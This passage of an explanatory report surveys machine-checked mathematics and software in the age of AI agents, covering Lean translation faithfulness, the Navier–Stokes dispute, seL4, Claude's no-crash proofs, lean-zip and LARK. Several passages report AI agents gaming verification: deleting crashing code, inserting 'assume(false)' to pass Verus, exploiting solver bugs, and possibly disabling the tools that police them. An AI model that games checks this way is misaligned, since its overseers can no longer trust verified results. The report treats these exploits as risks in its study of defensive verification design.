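Adding more judges may not help. If two AI systems make partly different mistakes, their agreement is some evidence of faithfulness, just as it is with proof checkers. But language models often learn from similar text, so the evidence could be weak, and its strength can't be measured without people's judgements to compare against. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) argues that agreement between AI systems is no evidence of faithfulness, because two systems can misread a claim in the same way, but this is too strong when their mistakes partly differ.

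Proof attempts are also an unreliable test of whether a translated statement matches the original. *FaithformBench* (2026), a benchmark of models' translations of reasoning steps into Lean, acknowledges that its results depend partly on quirks of Lean's proof search. A proof attempt could fail because the reasoning step is wrong, the translation is wrong or the search is too weak.

### Is faithful translation impossible?

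Bastounis and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot solve this problem in general. They write that faithful translation "is harder than any computational problem", including the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which Alan Turing proved no program can solve.

The argument extends the example with r. A textbook author writes down a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines N as the least n for which p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. They then set r = 1/(N + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. This is true if N exists and meaningless if it doesn't, so a faithful translator has to refuse the text when N does not exist. The steps are:

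1. By a theorem of Davis, Putnam, Robinson and Matiyasevich, with a later refinement, for every program there is a polynomial of this kind that has a solution for a given n exactly when the program stops on input n.
2. For that polynomial, N exists exactly when there is some input on which the program runs forever.
3. Deciding whether such an input exists, for every possible program, is impossible even for a machine that could solve the halting problem.
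4. Therefore no translator can always know when to refuse.

The phrase "any computational problem" comes from a scale that counts how many limits a problem needs. The halting problem needs one, because a solver can run the given program for longer and longer, answering "no" until that program stops and "yes" from then on. The answer is eventually right, although an observer may not know when. The problem about N needs two limits. Definitions with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists" need three, four and so on, so a translator that handled every such definition would have to solve problems beyond any finite level of the scale.

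The mathematics is sound, but the result is weaker than the slogan. A translator could put the existence of N into the formal statement: "there is a least such n, and the identity holds for it". This expresses what the author assumed, and the translator can write it without knowing whether N exists. Whoever tries to prove the statement must then show that N exists, and the kernel will reject any proof if it does not. Bastounis and colleagues get their result by requiring the translator to determine whether N exists.

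The theorem also applies only to a translator that must give a definite answer for every possible text. It does not cover one that can reply "undecided", a verdict that Eigner and colleagues permit. Human readers cannot decide for every polynomial whether N exists either. Mathematicians usually avoid this problem by proving that an object exists before they use it. Similarly, AI systems prove difficult theorems even though no program can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable.

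Still, nobody can build a perfect automatic translator and then stop checking it. How often actual translators go wrong has to be measured, and the Meta project's results on this are more worrying than the theorem.

### The Navier–Stokes dispute

Bastounis and colleagues also compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean version. Besides the lemma that needs five extra derivatives in Lean and four in the paper, they found that the two versions differ in how they bound the effect of pressure far from the centre of the flow. The paper's bound uses the size of a velocity field. The Lean bound also uses the field's gradient because it is proved differently, and neither bound can simply replace the other.

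They attribute such differences to how the AI system works. It receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, then revises its Lean code until Lean accepts it. This process doesn't reward following the written argument, and if the argument contains an error, the system has to depart from it to succeed.

Eigner and colleagues call a Lean proof statement-faithful if it establishes the author's claim, and argument-faithful if it also follows the author's reasoning. If OpenAI's proof is statement-faithful and the kernel accepts it, the theorem is true, and nobody needs the written proof to establish that. Bastounis and colleagues show only that OpenAI's proof isn't argument-faithful, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

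The reply succeeds on the truth of the theorem, but it does not cover other uses of the paper. A mathematician who wants the four-derivative bound for her own problem can't rely on the Lean file, which proves a weaker one. She has to check the paper's proof herself or see whether she can manage with five derivatives. Papers contain many such intermediate results, and other mathematicians often cite them more than the main theorem.

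The written proof also matters to people who want to understand why the theorem holds. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes claims verified in Lean, but regards this as basically an appeal to authority. He thinks a mathematician comes to know a result by trying and failing to doubt it, and that relying on Lean leaves this work to the software. Bastounis and colleagues add that a wrong explanation, accepted because some Lean proof exists, would be worse than no explanation. These objections matter to a researcher who hopes to extend the result, though an engineer who only needs the result can ignore them.

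An AI system could write an explanation of the Lean proof to replace the original paper. Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would still have to check that the explanation matches the code. However, a mistake in the explanation would not cast doubt on the theorem.

A separate dispute concerned the problem itself. In September 2026, Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that most experts had been trying to find a blow-up with no outside force. Charles Fefferman's official description of the million-dollar prize problem, written in 2000, includes an option that allows an outside force, and OpenAI's proof depends on a very contrived one. Three mathematicians then proved that the proof's method cannot work without such a force. Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Howlett that the prize problem is settled, but added, "The most important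 problem is unsolved".

Comparing the Lean statement with the official wording would have found nothing wrong, because the official wording allowed something that most specialists were not interested in. This had hardly mattered for 26 years. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore distinguish the proposition in Lean, the theorem in the paper and the achievement claimed in publicity. A review can confirm that the Lean proposition matches the paper's theorem without settling whether the publicity is accurate.

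### Remedies

Some of these problems are much easier to prevent than to find afterwards. The simplest precaution is to keep the statement in a short file separate from the proof. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, argued for a collection of such files for open problems, each importing only Mathlib. Comparator can then confirm that a submitted proof proves exactly that statement. Somebody other than the prover has to supply the file, and other people should have time to find mistakes in it before anyone claims a proof. Eleven months before a proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared, Elliot Glazer wrote in the same thread that he thought Mathlib's statement of it had already been thoroughly scrutinized.

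This works well for famous conjectures. Timothy Chow pointed out in the thread that an ordinary theorem in a preprint is harder to audit, because its only formal statement usually comes from the paper's author, and an average referee would struggle to tell whether it matches the text. Papers announced by an AI company are mostly of this kind. Someone who already knows what they want proved could write the formal statement before the AI system starts work, but when the system chooses its own theorems, the statement has to come afterwards.

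Even a statement in a separate file depends on definitions, which people can test by proving simple facts about them. Joseph Myers, another contributor to the thread, distinguished the lemmas needed to show that a definition means what its author intended from the larger set needed to make it convenient to use. A reviewer often needs only the smaller set. For example, the smallest sporadic group, M₁₁, is the only simple group with 7,920 elements. If a library contains a proof that its M₁₁ is simple and has 7,920 elements, a reader who trusts the library's definitions of "simple" and "number of elements" doesn't have to check how it constructs M₁₁.

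It also helps to try to break the statement. Eigner and colleagues recommend changing one condition at a time and rerunning the check. With Fermat's Last Theorem, replacing "n is at least 3" with "n is at least 2" should make the proof fail, because 3² + 4² = 5². If the proof still passes, something is wrong, perhaps contradictory assumptions earlier in the file, from which any conclusion would follow. Another test is to look for a proof that the statement is false, which takes one line for Buzzard's faulty version. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written verified software, rewards this by accepting, besides ordinary solutions, a machine-checked proof that one of its own specifications cannot be met. Looking for disproofs finds only statements that are too strong, so it complements the search for ones that are too weak.

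Putting definitions in a reviewed library spreads the work of checking them. Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 700 contributors, according to Hales. It has just over 100,000 definitions, or almost three theorems for each, and a badly wrong definition would probably have made some of those theorems unprovable. A mistake that got through could invalidate everything built on it, as Bastounis and colleagues warn about automatic translations in particular. Tau Ceti has enough theorems to test its definitions this way, but for now it lacks people to review them.

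Finally, two people or systems can formalise the same claim separately and prove in Lean that their versions are equivalent. The kernel checks the proof, so no judge has to compare the versions by eye. In CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems, a model's specification likewise passes if it is provably equivalent to a reference. The audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) nevertheless had to correct the benchmark itself. If a reference is faulty, an equivalent specification has the same fault and still passes.

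Equivalence is informative only if the two formalisations are independent. Eigner and colleagues require each tool's version to start from the original wording, never from another tool's code. They also have a person decide how to read ambiguous wording, such as whether "natural numbers" include 0 or whether "the largest value is 0.37" is exact or rounded. When a run is unattended and the answer could change whether the claim is true, their system checks both readings as separate claims. In their small example, it refuted one reading and proved the other. That example had only two claims, so it is weak evidence of how the procedure would perform on a real paper.

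### How much a reviewer still has to read

If the kernel is sound and the list of axioms is clean, a reviewer can skip the proof but still has to read the theorem as the author claims it, the Lean statement, every definition behind it that isn't in a trusted library, and any assumptions declared earlier in the file. The table gives estimated times for the Lean part, assuming a careful expert reads 100 lines an hour.

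| Theorem | Lean to read | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One line, using Mathlib's definitions | Minutes |
| Riemann hypothesis | A few lines, using Mathlib's definitions | Minutes |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines | About 56 hours |
| Hodge conjecture (statement only) | Over 10,000 lines | Over 100 hours |

The last row comes from a proposed addition to Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a collection of open problems written in Lean. Mathlib lacks some definitions the conjecture needs, so the conjecture's statement alone is almost twice as long as the definitions behind the classification.

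The reading speed is a guess, and some definitions would take far longer than others, but the saving is so large that the guess hardly affects it. At the same speed, one person would need over 200 working years to read all 43.1 million lines of the classification, while the definitions would take about a week and a half. Lemmas that characterize each group would shorten that time further, and once Mathlib includes the definitions, the next reader can skip most of them.

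The saving is smaller for a large collection of little-known results. In OpenAI's October release, about 250 theorems have Lean files that state the main result. If comparing each theorem with its Lean statement took two hours on average, checking them all would take one expert about 500 hours, or three months of full-time work. The job would need several experts, since few people know enough about all the fields involved. Referees would still need to read the proofs in the roughly 400 papers with no Lean code.

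## Machine-checked software, from libraries to GPU code

Machine learning research depends more on programs than on theorems. A typical experiment is a Python script that calls libraries written in C and C++, which pass the heavy arithmetic to a graphics processor (GPU). A mistake at any of these levels can change a result without producing an error message. In principle, a researcher could provide code with a proof that it works, but the theorem would have to state what the code is supposed to do.

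### seL4 and the old price of a proof

For years the best-known verified program was seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that keeps other programs from interfering with each other. This kind of kernel is unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant. In *Pre-QED*, a paper on what to prove about software, Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026) report that seL4 took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify. The proof had 200,000 lines for 8,700 lines of C, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a short online summary. That is 23 lines of proof and roughly half a working day per line of code.

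The seL4 theorem shows that the C code does what its formal specification requires, which is a much stronger guarantee than not crashing. The project's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind the theorem.

| Assumption | Details |
|---|---|
| Assembly code is correct | About 340 lines on ARM processors, mainly for entering and leaving the microkernel |
| Hardware works as specified | Includes nobody tampering with it |
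| Caches and address translation behave | The assembly code has to manage them properly |
| Start-up code is correct | About 1,200 lines |
| Memory behaves normally while the microkernel runs | The developers proved the conditions they thought this needs |
| Other devices do not overwrite memory | A driver for a device with direct memory access needs its own proof |
| No secrets leak through timing | Affects only the confidentiality proof |

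The developers admit that the proof does not guarantee that their list of conditions for normal memory behaviour is complete. They write, "you have to trust us that we got all necessary conditions". They advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about this list before the proof assistant, Isabelle.

Few projects could spend half a day per line. Kleppmann argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that AI would remove this obstacle. He reasoned that it does not matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. He would rather have AI-written code with a proof than handwritten code "with all its artisanal bugs". He also thought it virtually impossible to get an invalid proof past a checker, but the kernel bugs of summer 2026 show that this claim was too strong.

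### From fuzz test to theorem

Ten months later, Anthropic and the company Theorem tried this on existing software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, according to the headline of Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The work took a few weeks.

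The team avoided writing specifications by reusing tests that the libraries already had. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. To fuzz a library, a developer writes a harness, a short function that takes a block of bytes and feeds it to the library. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, runs such harnesses continuously. Lim and colleagues describe how the team turned one into a theorem:

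1. The team compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design. The compiler adds checks that stop the program when it touches memory it should not, so a silent error becomes a crash.
2. A tool combines this program with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates a theorem. The theorem is that for every input under 64 MB, and for every memory layout and operating-system response that the model allows, the program ends normally.
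3. A Claude agent writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.
4. If the agent finds a real bug, it patches the library. The tool generates a new theorem from the patched program, and the agent proves that one.

The agent could cheat in the fourth step by deleting any library code that might crash instead of fixing it. The team therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited a log of every change.

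A fuzzer can only sample the more than 10^150,000,000 possible inputs under 64 MB, and it favours small ones because they run faster. Some of the bugs that Claude found need an input of tens of megabytes, so a fuzzer is unlikely to find them. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude found hundreds of bugs in all, including a memory overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

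Fuzzers had already tested these libraries, and some of the bugs had gone unnoticed for years, so the method clearly finds bugs that random testing misses. The bug count doesn't show how much the proofs contributed, because Claude had to read the code very closely to write them and might have found some of the bugs by reading alone.

A typical proof has 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction, but nobody needs to read it. According to Lim and colleagues, people do need to trust that the harness and theorem express the right property, that the models of the processor and of Linux match the real ones, and that Rocq and the platform under it are sound. Nobody needs to trust the compiler, because the proof is about the compiled program. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, still calls what must be trusted "huge", because the two models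 need checking too.

### What one call to a library can prove

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, object to the theorems themselves. Their example is an invented library that lets a client open a data stream, read from it any number of times, and close it. The read function should never return more bytes than remain, but a bug makes it compare the request with the stream's total length instead of the number of bytes left.

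Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a client requests 40. The library correctly returns bytes 1 to 40. If the client requests 40 more, only 24 remain, but the library checks the request against the total of 64, so it tries to return bytes 41 to 80 and reads 16 bytes of memory that belong to something else. A typical harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On a first read the remainder equals the total, so the harness can never crash. The agent can correctly prove this for every input up to 64 MB, even though the library is unsafe.

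For 29 of the libraries with published proofs, Lim and colleagues found that an average of 22.1 per cent of the functions offered to clients appear in the harness. This probably understates how much code the proofs cover, since a harness that calls a single "parse" function may exercise most of a library indirectly. But it is a fair measure of how many ways of using the library the theorems do not cover.

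Their remedy is a harness that treats its input as a list of instructions. Each pair of bytes selects an operation (open, read or close) and its argument. The harness skips any operation a well-behaved client would not attempt, such as reading a closed stream. Every legal sequence of calls then corresponds to some input, so a proof about all inputs covers all legal clients. AI agents wrote such harnesses for the 29 libraries, and the researchers reviewed them. The harnesses raised average coverage to 89.3 per cent.

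Nobody has yet proved these larger theorems, which Lim and colleagues published as a challenge. A prover can follow each step of a fixed sequence of calls, but when the sequence can be any length, it needs an invariant, a fact that holds at the start and that every operation preserves. For the stream, the invariant is that the current position never passes the end. The faulty read breaks it by moving the position to 80 in a stream of 64, so attempting the proof would expose the bug. Real libraries need far more complicated invariants. The new harnesses also depend on an AI system's reading of the documentation, so people have to trust that reading too.

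Anthropic stated the limits of its theorems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the theorems hold under conditions that include a single thread, a fixed memory budget and the modelled environment, and that the libraries may have other bugs. Anthropic is also publishing the theorems that Claude could not prove. The proofs are restricted to RISC-V, while far more computers in use have x86 processors. A week after Anthropic's announcement, Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) presented a machine-checked proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux, which Leip believes is the first such proof. The x86 instruction set is notably harder to model than RISC-V.

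Even a proof for every legal client would cover only crashes, so a compression library that always returned an empty file would pass. Such mistakes are logic bugs, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should behave. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, according to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). Some harnesses do test more than crashes, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and stopping the program if the result differs from the original. A theorem about such a harness covers that comparison too. Claude also proved, according to OpenNET, that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression algorithm follows its published standard, which is a much stronger kind of theorem.

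### Two bugs in a verified compression program

Another version of zlib, lean-zip, shows how bugs survive in verified software. Ten AI agents wrote it in Lean and proved properties of it. One of the main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data under one gigabyte returns the original. A program that just copied its input would satisfy this too, so the agents also needed theorems about the format, such as its Huffman codes and checksums.

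The programmer who writes To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! had Claude attack lean-zip, after removing the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Over about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times and found no memory errors in the verified code. Claude, which did not know about the proofs, called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

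The fuzzers found two bugs, both in code that the proofs didn't cover. One was in the ZIP archive reader, about which the agents had proved nothing. An archive states the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip requested that much memory without first checking, as the ordinary unzip program does, whether the archive was that big. A 156-byte archive that listed several exabytes of contents therefore made the program run out of memory and stop.

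The other bug was in Lean's runtime. To store n bytes, the runtime allocates n + 24. It holds this sum in 64 bits, so the value wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. For a file with a stated size of 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum is 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23. The runtime then allocates only 23 bytes but lets the program write a practically unlimited number there. This overflow affected every version of Lean up to then.

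The first bug came from a missing specification, and the agents could have prevented it by proving that the archive reader never requests more memory than the file justifies. No theorem about lean-zip would have caught the second bug, because all such theorems assume that the runtime works. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2011 when they tested CompCert, a verified C compiler. They found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation stages.

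### Python and the first verified learning system

A proof about code that trains models first needs a precise definition of the programming language. Most researchers use Python, which has a manual but no such definition, so in practice its behavior is defined by CPython, the standard program for running it. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate CPython's C code into Lean, function by function. The agents tested each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs and proved facts about it, and a second agent then reviewed the work.

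By November the reviewing agents had accepted 4,071 functions, about 16 per cent of CPython, and the work had produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the reported bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory. The proofs concern the Lean copies, and only tests connect the copies to the C code, so a copy could differ from the original on an input nobody tried. Anthropic's approach avoids this gap by proving theorems about the compiled program itself, but those theorems prove much less about what the program computes.

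Much earlier, *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics* (2017), by Daniel Selsam, Percy Liang and David Dill, presented Certigrad, a small machine learning system that they wrote and proved correct in Lean. Certigrad trains models by gradient descent, which uses the gradient of a model's error to repeatedly adjust its parameters in the direction that most reduces the error. When a model includes random steps, a program can only estimate the gradient by sampling. Selsam and colleagues proved that Certigrad's estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average. Selsam later found three of the 2026 bugs in Lean while at OpenAI.

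A model with one parameter m draws a random number e from the standard normal distribution, and its error is (m + e)². The average error is m² + 1, so the true gradient is 2m. A correct program returns 2(m + e), which averages 2m. If a programmer forgets the 2 and returns m + e, the program still moves m in the right direction, but half as fast. Training still works, so a researcher might blame the slow progress on the method or the settings. An attempt to prove that the program's average output is 2m would fail immediately.

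Such bugs matter for research because they can make a good idea look bad. Selsam and colleagues used Certigrad to train a type of model called a variational autoencoder, and it performed comparably to the same model in TensorFlow, a standard library. Their proof assumed numbers had unlimited precision, but the running program used ordinary rounded arithmetic.

### Certified GPU code

Most of the computing in a modern experiment happens in GPU routines. Programmers call these kernels too, but "routine" avoids confusion with proof checkers. The fastest ones use low-level instructions, and AI agents now write such routines faster than experts can check them. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves in Lean that such a routine computes what a model's definition in PyTorch, a widely used library, requires.

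Write S for the PyTorch definition and K for the routine. The theorem is that for every input x, and every starting state s of the GPU that holds x in the agreed place,

K, started in s, finishes without a fault and leaves S(x) in the agreed place.

The theorem covers every starting state, so K cannot pass by depending on leftover data elsewhere in memory.

The certificate consists of a Lean proof and a list of the premises it relies on. Anyone can recheck the proof without rerunning LARK. If LARK fails to produce a certificate, the routine may still be correct. The premises are the same for every routine in a given task:

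- a model of how the GPU's threads, registers and memory behave;
- the meaning of each instruction in the GPU language;
- the translator that combines these meanings into a model of a whole routine;
- the Lean version of the PyTorch definition, and the agreed places for inputs and outputs.

Human experts check these premises before any routine is submitted, and agents write none of the GPU model, so the untrusted agents do not choose the assumptions.

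A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and no proof could consider every order in which their steps might happen, so the GPU model runs them one after another. This gives the same result only if no two threads interfere with each other's data between synchronisation points. LARK must first prove this for each routine.

In one example, a matrix multiplication routine loads a slab of numbers into shared memory, multiplies it and loads the next slab. Before each new load, the routine needs a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Without the barrier, a fast thread can overwrite numbers that a slower one is still reading. The faulty routine can still pass every test on a particular GPU if the timing happens to work out, but nothing guarantees that timing. When the barrier is missing, LARK's proof attempt fails and identifies two threads with conflicting accesses to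 the same memory cell.

Zhang and colleagues first tested LARK on a benchmark called KernelCraft. It certified 10 of the 12 basic routines with the language model GLM 5.3, and all five routines in a harder set, which combine several operations, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5. It also rejected every routine that the researchers had deliberately altered to compute something else. They then took ten routines at random from popular open-source programs for running language models. LARK certified nine and found a real, previously unknown thread conflict in the tenth. One faulty routine in ten is striking for widely used code, but with a sample this small, the true rate could be below 1 per cent or above 40.

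LARK models the GPU as having unlimited memory, so a routine it certifies could still write outside the space set aside for it. The Anthropic project's theorems rule out such writes but mostly do not establish that the output is correct, so a user who wants both guarantees needs two proofs.

### Checkers written by AI agents

Many verification tools do not produce proofs that a kernel can check. Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, translates a program and its specification into logical formulas and uses a solver called Z3 to check whether any input violates the specification. If Z3 returns "unsatisfiable", meaning that no such input exists, Verus accepts the program. Solvers are large programs, and researchers have found dozens of soundness bugs in Z3. An agent rewarded for passing Verus has a reason to find more of these bugs, or an easier way to pass. In an earlier project,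 a model learned to insert the line "assume(false)", from which any claim can be proved.

In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, Philipp (2026) has solvers deliver a certificate with each negative answer. For example, no choice of two yes-or-no variables x and y meets all four of these conditions, numbered in order: "x or y", "x or not y", "not x or y" and "not x or not y". A two-step certificate shows this. The first step is "x must be true, by conditions 1 and 2": if x were false, condition 1 would require y and condition 2 would forbid it. The second is "contradiction, by the first step and conditions 3 and 4": with x true, condition 3 requires y and condition 4 forbids it. The certificate names the conditions to use, so the checker never has to search and can be small. For inequalities, the certificate includes multipliers like those in the workshop example.

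AI agents write the checkers as well. For most kinds of certificate they produce two:

1. Agents write a specification in Isabelle, a checker, and a proof that the checker accepts only valid certificates.
2. A person reviews the specification for its meaning, and other agents look for counterexamples. The environment then blocks the agents that work from the specification from editing it.
3. Other agents write a faster checker in Rust and verify it with Verus against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle specification.

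No person reads the code or the proofs. Each checker comes with a list of what its user must still trust, such as the code that reads input files. Because Verus relies on Z3, Philipp had the new checkers certify Z3's answers too, including those used to verify the checkers themselves. They certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. The project also found soundness bugs in three existing proof checkers and five solvers, including Z3.

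Philipp's team of agents had verified a checker's logic, but a test showed that the proof did not cover the step that prints the verdict. With two exit commands swapped, the program would still pass verification but print "verified" for every certificate it rejected. The agents then extended the proof to cover the choice of verdict. In a separate test with planted faults, the verified checkers stopped every attack, but the unverified tools used to police the agents let attacks through in six places. Philipp then fixed all six.

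The two checkers are not fully independent, since the agents that wrote the second could read the first's specification and proof. The policing tools also run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed. To fix these weaknesses, a separate team could write the second checker, and the policing tools could run on a machine that the agents cannot reach.

### Speed, rounding and usefulness

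Programmers write low-level GPU routines for speed, but LARK's theorem does not cover speed. The no-crash theorems require a program to finish but set no time limit, so even an extremely slow program would pass. This omission matters little because a recipient can time the code on their own machine.

Rounding is more troublesome. Half precision, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, has no number between 2,048 and 2,050. A program that adds 4,096 ones one at a time reaches 2,048 and stays there, because 2,049 rounds back down. If it adds the ones in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, it gets 4,096. The two methods agree in exact arithmetic, so a proof like LARK's or Certigrad's would hold for both. Zhang and colleagues leave rounding to tests.

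Formal methods can handle rounding, and one of Philipp's checkers deals with floating-point numbers bit by bit. The difficulty is choosing which theorem to prove. A fast GPU routine deliberately adds numbers in a different order from the PyTorch definition, so requiring identical results would reject most useful routines. Bounding the difference would be more sensible, but people usually have to find out by experiment how large a difference training can tolerate.

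A proof that code is correct also cannot show that the method it implements is useful. Suppose an AI system invents a new way of adjusting a model's parameters and proves that its program follows the published formula. The proof rules out a bug in that program as the explanation for a surprising result. But the new method might have beaten the old one because the researcher tuned its settings carefully and left the old method on its defaults, even if neither program had bugs.

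## Formal proofs about learning algorithms and trained networks

Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a training method will work. A proof assistant can check its theorems like any others. Most of these theorems cover an algorithm or a whole class of models, on any data that meets certain conditions, but a few cover a single trained network with its actual weights.

### A bound on test error, worked with numbers

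Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 candidate models and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples. By chance, each model's measured error rate will differ a little from its true error rate on the whole population the examples come from. Some models will look better than they are, and the researcher is likely to pick one of those.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far chance can move one measurement. If the n test examples are independent draws from the population, a model's measured and true error rates differ by more than t with probability at most 2e^(−2nt²). Extending this to all 1,000 models takes three steps:

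1. For one model and 10,000 examples, the probability of a gap larger than t is at most 2e^(−20,000t²).
2. The probability that at least one of 1,000 models has such a gap is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, which is 2,000e^(−20,000t²). This step is called the union bound.
3. Setting that sum equal to 0.05 gives t² = ln(40,000)/20,000, so t is about 0.023.

With 95 per cent confidence, all 1,000 measured error rates are within about 0.023 of the true ones, including the rate of whichever model the researcher picks. A model with a measured error of 0.100 would then have a true error between 0.077 and 0.123. The margin would be 0.014 for a single model and only 0.030 for a million, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of models.

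A kernel can check every step of this derivation, but not whether the 10,000 examples were drawn independently, whether they came from the population the researcher cares about, or whether the researcher finalized the models before drawing the examples. In Lean these conditions are hypotheses about random variables, and a file of test questions contains no record of how the questions were collected.

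The theorem is still correct when its conditions fail, but it does not apply. If the examples are 1,000 questions, each reworded ten times, only 1,000 draws are independent and the margin grows to 0.073. If the test questions leaked into the training data, a model could memorise the answers and have a measured error of zero, whatever its true error.

### Learning theory in Lean

The union bound needs a finite list of models, and even a linear model with ten adjustable weights has infinitely many settings. The usual remedy is to group settings that behave almost alike and apply the bound to one representative of each group. If the weights lie in a ball of radius 1 and each setting must be within 0.1 of a representative, then (1 + 2/0.1)¹⁰ (about 17 trillion) representatives are enough. With 10,000 test examples, the margin is then 0.041, plus an allowance for the difference between a model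 and its representative.

Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, proved that count in Lean as part of a library of about 30,000 lines. One of its main results is Dudley's entropy integral, which repeats the grouping at ever finer scales and adds up the contributions. Another limits how far a smoothly varying function of many random numbers can deviate from its average. Sonoda and colleagues had already formalised simpler bounds based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. Zhang, Lee and Liu say those bounds are loose because they cover the whole class at once. The new library considers only the models close to the best one.

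The project took about 500 hours of supervised work with Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The AI proved about 15 per cent of the results alone, and people had to intervene in another 15 per cent. For the rest, people supplied a sketch or a full written proof. Much of the difficulty came from the textbooks, which compress long arguments into a sentence and leave out conditions, such as the existence of certain averages.

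The team also caught three false statements that had survived several rounds of the AI's own review. One used a rectangle to bound the area under a curve from above, which fails if the curve rises above the rectangle. The AI kept reporting that it could not finish the proofs, and a person then found counterexamples.

The paper also includes a true but too weak statement about fitting a linear model to n noisy measurements. The textbook theorem is that the prediction error is at most C₁σ²r/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r), where σ is the size of the noise, r is the number of independent input features, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Doubling the data therefore halves the bound.

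In the printed Lean version, "there exist C₁ and C₂" comes after the sample size, the data and the fitting method. The constants can therefore differ for every data set, and doubling the data need not halve the error bound. The statement would hold even for a method that did not use the measurements, because a large enough C₁ makes the bound exceed any finite error and a small enough C₂ makes the required probability arbitrarily low. The proof may well yield fixed constants, in which case moving them to the front of the statement would repair the theorem. But Zhang, Lee and Liu describe the library as human-verified, so careful people can miss this kind of mistake.

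In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and each situation depends on the one before, so one cannot assume independent draws. Q-learning, one of the oldest methods, keeps an estimate of how valuable each action is in each situation. Suppose the estimate for an action is 5, and the program takes it, receives a reward of 1 and reaches a situation where the best action has an estimated value of 10. If the program discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.9, the value implied by this experience is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 5 to 10, to 5.5.

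In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (2025), Shangtong Zhang proved in Lean that these estimates converge to the true values with probability 1. He also proved that linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates how good a situation is from a list of its features, converges with probability 1. The theorems assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. Zhang started with no knowledge of Lean and finished in three months of part-time work, using chatbots as tutors and search engines.

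Zhang argues for formal proofs by citing errors in published work. A 2012 paper on a related method passed peer review, but its erratum suggests that a major result is entirely wrong. Another peer-reviewed paper contained what later researchers called a pseudoproof, and the second edition of a standard textbook repaired a major gap in the first. People found these errors without Lean, so they are evidence that the field's proofs are unreliable but don't show how well Lean detects mistakes.

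Formalising exposed a gap in a claim about earlier machine-checked work. In 2024 Chevallier formalised a general convergence theorem in Isabelle and stated that a proof for Q-learning was very close. Zhang points out that the theorem applies only if the step sizes for every pair of situation and action add up to infinity, so the program must keep returning to every pair often enough. This requirement is met under moderate assumptions, but that is hard to prove formally, partly because the proof needs a precise definition of probability over infinitely long histories.

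The Q-learning theorem covers only the limit, so it gives no guarantee about the estimates after a million steps, which is the kind of result an engineer would need. Zhang expects the same framework to yield rates of convergence but had not formalised any.

In November 2025 he also judged that language models could not do the project alone or with little help. Ten months later, AI agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, so the labour is now a much smaller obstacle than he thought. Choosing the right statements to prove is still difficult, as the linear-model theorem shows.

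### Assumptions hidden in a theorem's statement

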